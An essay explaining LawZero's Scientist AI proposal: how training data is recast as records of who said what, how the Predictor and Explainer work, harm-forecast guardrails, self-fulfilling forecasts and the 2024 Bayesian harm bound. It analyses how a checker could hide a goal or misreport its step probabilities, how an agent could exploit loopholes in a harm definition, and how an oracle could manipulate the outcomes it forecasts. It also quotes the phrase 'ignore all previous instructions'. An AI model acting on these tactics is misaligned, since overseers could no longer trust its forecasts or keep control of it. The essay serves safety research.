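Tests on a finished checker can miss a hidden goal, so LawZero also tries to remove one source of goals, the imitation of human writing, before training starts. Scientist AI would learn from much of the same text as a language model, but it would be trained to treat that text as evidence about the world and the people who wrote it.

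Suppose a company's brochure says that its electric heater is safe. A language model trained on the brochure becomes more likely to write such sentences in similar contexts. This helps the model write brochures, but it has little to do with whether the heater is safe.

### Recording who said what

Contextualisation turns the sentence into something like "Norvale's 2025 brochure stated that the heater is safe", which is true even if the heater is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act. It gives the source, place of publication and date, and commits the system only to the fact that the source made the statement. They reserve another format, the factual observation, for direct measurements, actual program output and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act by default.

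The idea that speaking is a kind of action comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished uttering a sentence from what the speaker does in uttering it and from its effect on the listener. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies this to chatbots. A model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has made an assertion it cannot justify and has led the user to rely on that assertion. Norvale likewise printed a sentence, asserted that its heater is safe and tried to win customers. Contextualisation treats all three as information about Norvale and leaves open whether the heater is safe.

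The same treatment works for text that is neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said hello, and "Red is the best color" becomes a record of somebody's taste. This treatment also avoids taking sides in moral disputes, since people who disagree about moral truth can still agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues accept that this does not guarantee reaching the moral truth, if there is one.

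Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an internet full of text claiming that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make it more likely to do so. In contextualised data, the copies mainly add information about the people who make the claim. Repetition can still count as evidence when the sources are independent and have been right before, which is one reason to keep details about each source. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that a hidden command such as "ignore all previous instructions" would enter the system only as a record that somebody wrote those words. That could make the system harder to hijack, though an attacker might target the software that does the contextualising.

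It is not always clear which of the two formats a statement belongs in. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, while Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories people have communicated should be treated as communication acts. Somebody will have to settle many such cases, and mistakes could be serious. The Predictor can weigh a communication act against other evidence, but its training target treats every factual observation as true. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend data quality checks and more frequent abstention.

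They set requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm. Contextualising text at the scale of the internet requires software that can identify who is speaking and what they are claiming. An existing language model is the obvious candidate. If LawZero used one, its misreadings would become part of the Predictor's evidence.

### From a claim to a hidden fact

A system trained only on communication acts could still learn just to predict what people say. To make it learn about heaters as well as brochures, the design adds an Explainer, a trained model that proposes hidden facts, or latent variables, that could explain a piece of data. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. For the brochure, it has to propose "the heater is safe", and it may add others, such as "Norvale tested the heater". The Predictor, not the Explainer,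 assigns the probability that each proposal is true.

The data can settle the question. Suppose, for example, that 900 of every 1,000 heater models are safe, and that companies describe 99% of the safe models and 95% of the unsafe ones as safe. Then 891 safe models and 95 unsafe ones have a brochure like Norvale's, so the brochure raises the probability that this heater is safe from 90% to only 90.4%.

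The dataset also contains several fire service reports about the heater. Suppose 1% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones attract such reports, whatever their brochures claim. About 8.9 safe models and 28.5 unsafe ones then fit all the records, and the probability that the heater is safe is

8.9 / (8.9 + 28.5) ≈ 0.24.

A system that imitates brochures would still complete the sentence with "safe" almost every time, because companies call 986 of every 1,000 models safe. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things.

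The Predictor can learn this without anyone labelling the heater as safe or unsafe. The records are about 29 times as likely if the heater is unsafe as if it is safe (0.95 × 0.30 compared with 0.99 × 0.01). Training favours probabilities that explain the records, so it moves the Predictor towards "unsafe", though the prior odds of nine to one in favour of "safe" limit how far it moves. Recall notices, laboratory tests and customer reviews would all be evidence about the same hidden fact.

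The Predictor must still learn how people talk, because it has to explain their communication acts. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could recover an ordinary language model from a good Predictor by asking how likely each possible next word is to continue the text. LawZero's claim that the Predictor "never learns to imitate" people therefore needs some qualification, since it would contain the knowledge needed for imitation even though it would not normally imitate. Sampling text from it word by word would bring back the personas and their goals. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest accepting only factual questions and refusing questions about how agents would behave.

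### A target with only one solution

Ordinary pretraining aims at the distribution of human text. The Predictor's training aims at the Bayesian posterior instead. If P is the posterior and J measures a predictor's error, the requirement is

J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every predictor Q other than P.

A flattering answer can therefore lower the error only if it is also closer to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues had already emphasised in 2025 that the objective should have a single solution, and that more computing power would bring training closer to it. They contrasted this with evidence that current systems can become more prone to deception as developers scale up their training.

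The requirement doesn't provide a way to compute J. Nobody can calculate the posterior over everything that people might say about the world, so training can't measure the distance to it directly. Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies among the Predictor's answers. For example, suppose the Predictor gives 50% to "the thermostat is faulty", 50% to "the heater overheats" if the thermostat is faulty, and 40% to both being true. The first two answers imply 25% for both, so at least one of the three is wrong, and training can penalise the mismatch without anyone inspecting the heater.

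A conspiracy theory can be consistent, so training also needs data to rule out theories that fit badly and a prior to choose among the rest. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours shorter descriptions of how causes produce effects. They also require forecasts to reuse the causal mechanisms that explain past data, so a forecast of next winter's fires must use whatever explains last winter's. They specify what the objective must achieve and sketch part of its structure, but do not give a complete objective that an engineer could run, and even a perfect solution would be limited to what the data support.

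### Direct and reasoned predictions

The Predictor can answer in two ways. In direct mode, the network takes a question and returns a probability in one step. In reasoned mode, the Explainer proposes a small set of hidden facts, the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

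Suppose someone asks whether the heater will start a fire this year, and the direct answer is 0.5%. The Explainer then proposes "dust can jam the thermostat". The Predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and it estimates the chance of a fire at 10% if it is true and 0.1% if it is false. The reasoned answer is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.1% ≈ 3.1%,

about six times the direct one. With many hidden facts, the system can't work through every combination, so it draws samples of which facts are true and averages over those. It can also show the user the facts it relied on. Bengio and colleagues compare these to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a theorem than a first impression would.

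Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer doesn't have to be neutral, because the Predictor judges whatever it proposes. They compare the Explainer to a powerful but untrusted prover whose work is checked by a weaker, trusted verifier. The mathematics partly supports this. If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, averaging over any set of hidden facts would give the same answer, so the Explainer could not bias it. But the direct answer would then already be correct, and the Explainer would be unnecessary. The Explainer helps only when the Predictor is inconsistent, and in that case the answer does depend on which facts the Explainer proposes. The Predictor can reject false proposals, but it has no obvious way to detect that a relevant fact is missing. For example, if the Explainer never mentioned thermostats, the estimate would stay at 0.5%.

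### Epistemic caution

For a checker, the worst errors are confident ones, such as ruling out a danger that the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues define *epistemic caution* in terms of these errors. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, a predictor Q fails on a question y in context x if either

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2 while P(y | x) < 1 − ρ, or
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2 while P(y | x) > ρ.

At ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails if it assigns an event a probability below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%, or above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. An estimate of 3% for a fire therefore fails if the posterior is 12%, but an estimate of 6% passes even if the posterior is 60%, a much larger error, because 6% does not count as confident at this level. Smaller values of ρ matter for rarer harms. At ρ = 0.001, an estimate below 0.05% fails if the posterior is above 0.1%.

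A family of predictors is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions that produce such failures shrinks to zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Predictor has this property, but the proof relies mostly on the assumption that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions that people will ask it. Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and the posterior, so failures must become rare as the gaps close. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, so a developer can't use it to determine how much training is enough.

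The guarantee also concerns only how often the system makes errors, so it has the same weakness as a good average record. If a checker handled a million commands a day and failed on one in 100,000, it would make ten confident errors every day. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions.

### Whether factual statements keep their meaning

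Nearly all text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of claims, so the Predictor might see hardly any factual observations about business or politics and fail to learn what a factual statement means in those fields. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's compulsory proposals address this, because training makes the Predictor estimate whether each claim a source makes is true. This gives it practice with factual statements in every field the data cover. In mathematics and the sciences, measurements and proofs provide more direct practice.

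Practice alone does not ensure that the Predictor learns the right meaning. It could learn to treat "the heater is safe" as meaning "well-informed people would call the heater safe". The two readings agree on most records, but they differ when those people are mistaken or deceived, which is also when an independent checker would be most valuable.

Bengio and colleagues expect the rest of the data to determine what the words mean, an effect they call semantic anchoring. The same words describe both the hidden fact and what people claim, and the Predictor has to use them in a way that fits paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and statements by many authors. An odd meaning that only the Predictor used would fit some of these records badly or need a longer description, and a prior that favours short descriptions would make that meaning less probable.

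This argument is fairly convincing for heaters, because a faulty one can catch fire whatever the experts think. It is weaker for questions such as whether a manager meant to mislead investors. Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable, and on such questions informed opinion might fit the records about as well as the truth does. Text also omits much of the context that gave it its meaning. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models communication as a process in which context influences both what a speaker means and how the speaker words it. Norvale may have meant that the heater passed a legal test, or that a child can touch it without getting burnt. The brochure's source and date recover only part of that context.

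When the meaning remains unclear, the Predictor is supposed to give an uncertain answer instead of confidently choosing the wrong reading. Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computing power will produce this behaviour. Current models' skill with language gives the assumption some support, but the researchers note that this skill does not show that a hidden fact has the intended meaning.

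### Facts or habits of speech

The Explainer could also explain the brochure by a habit of speech, such as "companies call their products safe". If habits explained human text just as well as facts, training would do little to build up knowledge of heaters. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will be central to the best explanations. LawZero made the same point when it announced the paper, writing that the Predictor will work through "the most broadly explanatory hypotheses".

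There are three arguments for explaining what people write by facts about the world instead of by their habits. First, people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so a theory that includes those causes should predict their statements better. Second, one fact can explain many texts. A heater's faulty thermostat can account for fire reports, a recall notice and angry reviews, while a theory of habits needs a separate explanation for each. Third, facts constrain one another. The heater can't be both safe and unsafe in the same sense, although it can be true that one person called it safe and another called it unsafe.

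How well this premise holds depends on how much of the available text responds to the facts. In the example with invented numbers, the brochure barely changed the probability that the heater was safe, because companies write nearly the same thing either way. Habit is the better explanation of the brochure, and almost all of the change in probability came from the fire reports. If every text about a subject were like the brochure, the Predictor would learn about marketing, and its probabilities for the facts would stay close to the prior. That would be the right response to poor evidence, but it would make the Predictor much less useful in such fields. Bengio and colleagues present this premise and the one about meaning as needing tests in a real system, and they do not claim to have proved either.

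### Getting the system to reveal what it knows

A network's internal activity may contain information that does not appear in its answers. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021, is how to make a model's outputs reflect what it internally represents as true. Suppose a network has learned to tell dangerous heaters from safe ones but answers questions about safety with whatever a human inspector would conclude. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal this if the inspectors who wrote the test answers made the same mistakes.

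Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI reasons in sentences that people can read. A user can ask whether the heater is safe rather than what an inspector would say. In reasoned mode, the Explainer must state the hidden facts, and the Predictor's probabilities for those facts determine the answer. A false explanation that merely sounds good would not support the stated conclusion, and training penalises that inconsistency. In the thermostat example, the Predictor can't keep its 30% and 10% estimates and still report a 0.5% chance of fire.

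The system could, however, misreport the probabilities in its steps. If it reported 15% instead of 30% for the jammed thermostat, and 5% instead of 10% for a fire when the thermostat jams, the answer would fall from 3.1% to about 0.8%. Neither number would look absurd, and the argument would be consistent. Bengio and colleagues say training would penalise such an answer, as it does any departure from the posterior. The protection therefore comes from the training penalty, and a person reading the explanation might see nothing wrong.

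Bengio and colleagues also concede that some internal information may be impossible to express in language, so the Explainer could never state it. A process hidden in the network's weights might produce sensible explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety. The definition of epistemic caution doesn't rule this out either, because it compares only answers. They consider the problem partly solved and argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because it relies on harmful patterns of error being rare among possible Predictors.

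### Approximating the posterior

Even if all these premises hold, a real Predictor will only approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues respond that their accuracy claims describe what happens as data and computing power grow, and that operators can leave a margin for error in the meantime. For example, if the Predictor's estimates lie within two percentage points of the posterior, an operator who wants to catch every risk above 5% should act on any estimate of 3% or more.

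This is reasonable, but it requires knowing the size of the error, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. A margin of two percentage points is also useless for the rarest and most severe harms. A catastrophe with a posterior probability of 0.1% would be indistinguishable from one with a probability of zero, and an operator who treated both as dangerous would have to block everything.

Researchers already have methods for approximating posteriors over large sets of explanations. The probability of an explanation z is

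p(z) = s(z) / Z,

where s(z) is a score for how well z fits the data and the prior, and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible explanations. The score may be easy to compute, but the sum is not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. *PowerFlow* (2026), which trains language models to match a chosen distribution, uses the fact that Z stays the same whatever the model does. Training can therefore bring the model closer to the target without ever computing Z.

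PowerFlow does this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which a team including Bengio introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. If two explanations of a fire have scores of 3 and 1, ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to give the higher-scoring one every time. A GFlowNet should learn to give it 75% of the time and the other 25%. This matters for a checker because the less likely explanation may be the dangerous one.

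*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists uses of GFlowNets for discovering molecules, reconstructing evolutionary trees and learning structure in data. *GFlowPO* (2026) reports that researchers have used GFlowNets with language models to fill in missing text, produce chains of reasoning, solve mathematical problems and puzzles, and find prompts that make a model misbehave. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to the Explainer. It treats the reasoning that connects a question about an image to its answer as a hidden variable, and trains a model to sample from the posterior over possible lines of reasoning.

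These projects make the Explainer more plausible, but they don't amount to a Scientist AI. They approximate distributions for particular tasks, usually by adapting an existing language model. The Predictor would have to estimate whether almost any statement is true, given a whole library of contextualised records.

PowerFlow's measure of error is also awkward for a checker, because it heavily penalises a model for producing explanations that are very unlikely under the target but only lightly penalises omissions. A model that left out an explanation with a 2% share of the posterior, and got all the others in the right proportions, would have an error of −ln(0.98), or about 0.02. Training would push the model only weakly to recover that explanation, even if it were the one in which the heater catches fire. GFlowNets can also learn from examples that other methods have found, which may help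 if somebody already knows where to look for the missing explanation.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio and colleagues do not intend the Predictor to start from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned to imitate people, and further training might not remove all of its habits. Fornasiere and colleagues would start from a network with random weights. They argue that pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is very unlikely to make by chance.

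Training the Predictor from scratch simplifies the safety argument but makes the engineering more expensive. LawZero would have to contextualise a very large body of text and then teach a new network language, facts and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could match the predictive ability of an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and computing power, because contextualisation adds information and removes none, but they have not tested this. They say that fine-tuning an existing model on contextualised data could provide evidence of whether the method improves honesty and reasoning, although a model made this way would not be the system their argument describes.

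In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor and no working contextualiser. The list may be incomplete, since it also omitted the formal safety argument. The only experimental study listed tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

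## Turning a forecast of harm into a decision to block

A trained Predictor would only return probabilities, so something else has to decide whether to send an answer or run a command. In LawZero's design, that decision is made by the scaffold, the inspectable code around the Predictor. The scaffold becomes a guardrail when it uses forecasts of harm to block an output.

### The rule and its threshold

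The scaffold queries the Predictor twice about a harm, H, that people have named in advance. It obtains the probability of H if the system releases the output (p₁) and the probability of H if the system withholds it (p₀). The rise in log-odds is

Δ = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

and the guardrail blocks the output when Δ reaches a threshold α. A negative Δ counts as zero, so an output that makes harm less likely passes but earns no credit towards a riskier one.

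Both probabilities describe what would happen if the system took a certain step, not what usually accompanies it. People who ask a chatbot about antidotes are more likely than others to suffer poisoning, whatever the chatbot tells them. A guardrail that blocked answers associated with poisoning would refuse to answer the people who most need help. It can avoid this error by comparing the probability of harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it, for the same person and the same question.

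Bengio and colleagues state the rule for the Predictor's own answers. When the rule is applied to an agent's command, running the command corresponds to releasing an answer, and using some safe default corresponds to withholding one.

With α = 1, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.72 or more.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance if released | Percentage points added | Rise in log-odds | Result at α = 1 |
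|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 | block |
| 50% | 55% | 5 | 0.20 | pass |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.0002 | 1.10 | block |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 0.99 | pass |

The guardrail blocks the first output but passes the second, which adds more than five times as much harm. Across a thousand such decisions, the first would cause nine extra cases of harm and the second would cause fifty. In the last two rows, the guardrail blocks an output that raises the chance of harm by two in a million and passes one that raises it by almost one in four.

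This behaviour suits rare, catastrophic harms but not common ones. If half of a company's deployments already cause an outage, the rule lets an agent make outages considerably more likely. A developer could block an output when either measure rises too much, for example by 1 in log-odds or by two percentage points in probability. That would block all four outputs in the table, the first and third because of the rise in log-odds and the second and fourth because of the rise in probability. It would also lead to more refusals.

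The log-odds of zero are infinite, so Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small number ε with ε. If an engineer set ε at 0.1%, a rise from one in a million to one in 2,000 would have no effect, because the code would treat both as 0.1%. For the rarest harms, ε has to be far below any probability the operator cares about.

### A preference in the code

The guardrail responds to consequences, but the Predictor's training must not. Bengio and colleagues see no conflict, because the preference against H is an explicit criterion in the scaffold. If an operator increases α from 1 to 3, the guardrail starts to pass the output that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, but the Predictor still forecasts 1%. Training the Predictor on the guardrail's results would end this separation between forecast and decision. Rewarding it for fewer incidents would favour forecasts of harm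 that are too high, and rewarding it for finished tasks would favour ones that are too low.

Putting the preference in the code makes it visible but doesn't ensure that it is good. If the inequality were reversed, the same few lines would select the most harmful outputs. Bengio and colleagues require every choice in the scaffold to follow explicit, audited criteria, but this helps only if the operator submits to the audit. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the research programme, points out that no theorem about training can rule out someone adding a scaffold with goals. It calls this a governance problem, which seems right.

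### Who names the harm

Bengio and colleagues treat the choice of H as a value judgement that people should make, and they let designers write H in ordinary language. Their examples include a system that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, and a single actor gaining more than a specified amount of economic, computational or political resources. Lu and Bengio also want people to set the risk thresholds and decide which actions need human approval.

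Choosing H well is very difficult. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and training never rewards the Predictor for exploiting a gap in H. This is a good answer for the Predictor, but the agent that proposes the actions may have learned to get results by any route that works, including by exploiting gaps in H. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* listed a similar open problem in 2024, which is how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

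The way designers group harms also affects which commands get blocked. Suppose a hospital worries about service outages, which have a 20% chance of occurring this month, and permanent loss of patient records, which has a 0.1% chance. An agent's command would raise the second chance to 1% and leave the first unchanged. If the hospital names the two harms separately, the guardrail blocks the command. If it names a single harm, "an outage or a loss of records", and the two are independent, the combined chance rises from 20.1% to 20.8%. The log-odds rise by only 0.04, and the command runs. A long list of harms joined by "or" therefore protects people less than separate rules would, because a sharp rise in the chance of a rare harm barely changes the combined chance when the list also includes common harms.

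Ordinary language also leaves room for different readings. Say that H is "the agent leaks customer data", and the agent wants to send customer records to a contractor. On a broad reading of "leaks", the chance of harm is 90% if the agent sends them. On a narrow reading it is 0.1%, the same as if the agent does nothing. The Predictor is supposed to keep both readings open and average over them. Even if it gives the broad reading a weight of only 1%, the chance of harm comes to

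0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 1%,

and the guardrail blocks the transfer. Doubt about the meaning of a word thus counts towards blocking, without anybody writing a special rule for it. The drawback is that an unlikely reading can stop a great deal of legitimate work. The protection also fails if the Predictor has confidently settled on the wrong reading.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The rule uses withholding as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues say this assumes that withholding is the conservative option, which is usually true when nothing happens after a refusal. They say that when a refusal carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action.

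Suppose a reactor in a chemical plant is overheating, and an agent proposes to open a valve that would release some toxic gas. The chance that somebody gets hurt is 60% if the valve stays shut and 5% if it opens. If H is "somebody at the plant gets hurt", the rule works well, because opening the valve lowers the chance of H. If H is "toxic gas escapes", the guardrail blocks the valve and leaves the workers in greater danger.

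Even with the better definition, the rule can pass a dangerous proposal if the default is equally dangerous. Suppose the agent proposes to carry on with production as if nothing were wrong, which leaves the chance of injury at 60%. Doing nothing carries the same risk, so Δ is zero and the proposal passes. If the operator had made opening the valve the default, the same proposal would raise the chance from 5% to 60%, a rise of 3.35 in log-odds, and the guardrail would block it. Somebody therefore has to choose a sensible default for each kind of emergency before it happens.

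Lu and Bengio describe a more ordinary case, in which an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs a vulnerability, interrupts an essential service or introduces a new weakness. Refusing the patch avoids an interruption but leaves the vulnerability open to attackers, so a rule based only on interruptions would refuse too often. Lu and Bengio would have the Predictor forecast benefits as well as harms. They also allow for responses between permission and refusal, such as adding controls, asking the agent for a revised plan, passing the decision to a person or switching to a safe fallback.

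### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes the forecast itself is the output that might cause harm. Suppose people ask the Predictor whether a bank will fail this month, and depositors read the answer. A low probability leaves them calm, but a high one leads them to withdraw their money, which can bring the bank down. Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict.

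Write f(q) for the chance that the bank fails after the system publishes the forecast q. Bengio and colleagues want the published number to satisfy

q = f(q),

so that the Predictor would still endorse the forecast after taking its effect into account. Such a number is called a fixed point. (A counterfactual oracle avoids the issue, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read the answer.)

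There may be several fixed points. Suppose the bank has a 2% chance of failing as long as the published forecast is 10% or less. Above that, the chance rises in a straight line to 90% at a forecast of 50%, and stays at 90% for higher forecasts. Three forecasts would then be correct if published: 2%, about 16.7% and 90%. The bank's books are identical in all three cases, and its chance of failing differs only because its depositors have read different forecasts.

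An honest Predictor has no basis for choosing among these numbers, and it would be unwise to let training determine the choice. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes name manipulation through answers as a major concern about oracles evaluated on predictive accuracy. Accuracy scores tend to be highest when the outcome is almost certain, so if panic made the bank's failure 99% likely instead of 90%, a system that sought the best score would do better by publishing 99% and ruining the bank than by publishing 2%.

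Bengio and colleagues therefore give the choice to the scaffold, which must use an explicit, audited criterion, such as preferring the fixed point with the lowest predicted chance of H. If H is the bank's failure, the scaffold publishes 2%. The guardrail is a second check. If silence also leaves the chance of failure at 2%, publishing 16.7% would raise the log-odds by 2.28 and publishing 90% would raise them by 6.09, so the guardrail would block both at α = 1. But silence can also raise the chance of failure, because depositors who know that the system withholds dangerous forecasts may take a refusal as bad news. The Predictor has to include this effect when it estimates p₀.

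There may also be no fixed point. Suppose the central bank will guarantee all deposits if the published forecast reaches 30%. The chance of failure is 5% with the guarantee and 40% without it. Any forecast below 30% is too low, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high. At least one fixed point would exist if the chance of failure changed smoothly with the forecast instead of jumping at 30%.

In such cases, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can publish a forecast that comes close to satisfying the condition. The closest whole percentage is 29%, which is wrong by 11 points because it keeps the central bank from acting and leaves the bank with a 40% chance of failure. Publishing 30% would be wrong by 25 points but would cut the chance of failure to 5%. Bengio and colleagues accept both a small error and a low predicted harm as criteria for the scaffold but do not rank them. An operator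 who always chose the safer number would knowingly publish false forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with a system whose main appeal is honesty. Withholding the number and explaining the situation to the central bank might be better than either.

The Predictor's training target is still unambiguous, because training treats a published forecast as an event whose effects the Predictor must predict. Each question of the form "what happens if the system publishes 30%?" therefore has a single posterior answer. The ambiguity arises only when the scaffold decides which forecast to publish.

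### The 2024 bound on harm

The 2026 rule has a predecessor with a different kind of guarantee, described in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which one, and a majority vote might overrule that person. The committee can avoid understating the danger by acting on its most pessimistic member's estimate, because the correct estimate can't be higher.

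A far-fetched theory shouldn't be able to block every action, so the 2024 guardrail first ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. (The paper's symbol for this fraction is α, but the fraction is unrelated to the 2026 threshold.) The guardrail then blocks an action if the probability of harm under any remaining theory exceeds a limit C.

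Suppose four theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Under them, the chance of harm from some action is 0.1%, 0.5%, 20% and 90% respectively. With β = 1%, all four theories are kept and the guardrail uses 90% as the chance of harm. With β = 5%, the first three are kept and it uses 20%. With β = 10%, only the first two are kept and it uses 0.5%. The average over all four theories, weighted by their probabilities, is 3.6%. If C is 10%, the guardrail refuses the action when β is 1% or 5% and permits it when β is 10%.

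An operator can use the theorem to decide how small β has to be. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the risk of failure that the operator will accept. If β is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step, so the highest estimate in the set is never below the true chance of harm. The proof uses the fact that, although misleading evidence can lower the probability of the true theory, the chance that this probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. This holds even if the data change over time or depend on what the agent does.

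Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Another theory can then have a larger product only by predicting a higher chance of harm, so the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

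Both results assume that the theories can be listed one by one and that the true theory is among them, with a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* raises the strong objection that the bound is worthless if the true theory is missing. Checking that it is present would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve. The 2024 paper notes that even then, with independent data, belief can settle on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can be closest overall and still be wrong about a rare harm, and belief may not settle on one theory at all. For example, if a coin is fair and the system considers only a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails, its confidence will swing between the two forever.

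Because the system learns from records of harm, false records can mislead it. Two theories might differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, no evidence can separate the two theories. After the first false record, the evidence starts to favour the wrong one. If β is small enough, the guardrail will probably still be using both theories up to that point. It can therefore try to prevent the first act of tampering, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm, but it may be unable to recognise later ones.

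The guardrail also requires the posterior itself. In a 2024 post with the same title as the paper, a co-author described the work as "basically maths plus some toy experiments" and agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part.

### The price of caution

The theorem can require a very small β. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million and the operator wanted 99% confidence, β would have to be below one in a hundred million. Almost any theory that the data had not made extremely improbable would then stay in the set, and a single one that predicted a high probability of harm would be enough to block an action.

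Bengio and colleagues saw this effect in their 2024 experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the game "exploded" and ended. This gave the agent a reason to seek the outcomes the guardrail was meant to prevent, much as a company's profits can conflict with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

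With β near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. Explosions were rare, but the agent earned little, even when the researchers raised the limit C. With β near one, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing for the more elaborate method, because the settings that made it safer than averaging also made the agent nearly useless, at least in this game.

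Even an ideal guardrail that knew the true chance of an explosion allowed many explosions in the experiment when C was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Both C and α apply to each action separately, so neither limits the total risk over a deployment.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. More data won't necessarily fix overcaution, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

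### How the 2026 rule differs

The 2024 guardrail acts on the most pessimistic credible theory, while the 2026 rule uses the Predictor's single probability, which is meant to average over all theories. The 2026 rule is much easier to compute because it avoids finding the set of credible theories, which, according to the 2024 paper, is much harder than approximating the posterior. With the 2026 rule, however, the operator has to add caution by choosing a low α and leaving a margin for the Predictor's errors.

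The older rule compares the chance of harm with a fixed limit, so it would refuse every action whenever the danger already exceeded that limit. The 2026 rule instead measures how much the output raises the chance of harm. In the example with four theories, the average chance of harm was 3.6%, and half of that comes from the least likely theory, which the older guardrail ignores at β = 5%. If the chance without the action is 0.1%, the log-odds rise by 3.62 and the 2026 rule blocks the action at α = 1. If the chance without the action is already 3%, the log-odds rise by only 0.19 and the rule allows it.

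The guarantee has also changed. The 2024 theorem concerns the true probability of harm and assumes that the true theory is in the set. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the posterior, which reflects what the available evidence supports. They leave open whether that evidence is good enough to reveal the danger. This guarantee is weaker, but it is easier to state for a system that answers questions in ordinary language.

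Both p₁ and p₀ come from the same Predictor, so the rule is only as reliable as the Predictor's forecasts. If an output's posterior chance of harm were 1% but the Predictor reported 0.2%, and it reported 0.1% for withholding the output, the rise would shrink from 2.31 to 0.69 and the output would pass at α = 1. A lower threshold would block that output, but the output would still pass if the Predictor's forecast of harm were slightly lower too.

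## The argument that training will rarely produce a deceptive checker

A guardrail that compares two forecasts fails if the Predictor understates the chance of harm when it matters. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that does this often enough, and in the right situations, to cause serious harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) gave a mathematical argument that the chance of this is "extremely small" under stated conditions, and added that this is not an absolute guarantee. The argument depends almost entirely on those conditions, because the theorem takes only a few lines to prove.

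### Three premises

Suppose a mental-health chatbot talks to many people, and a Predictor checks each reply before the chatbot sends it. The harm H is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users who were well when they started.

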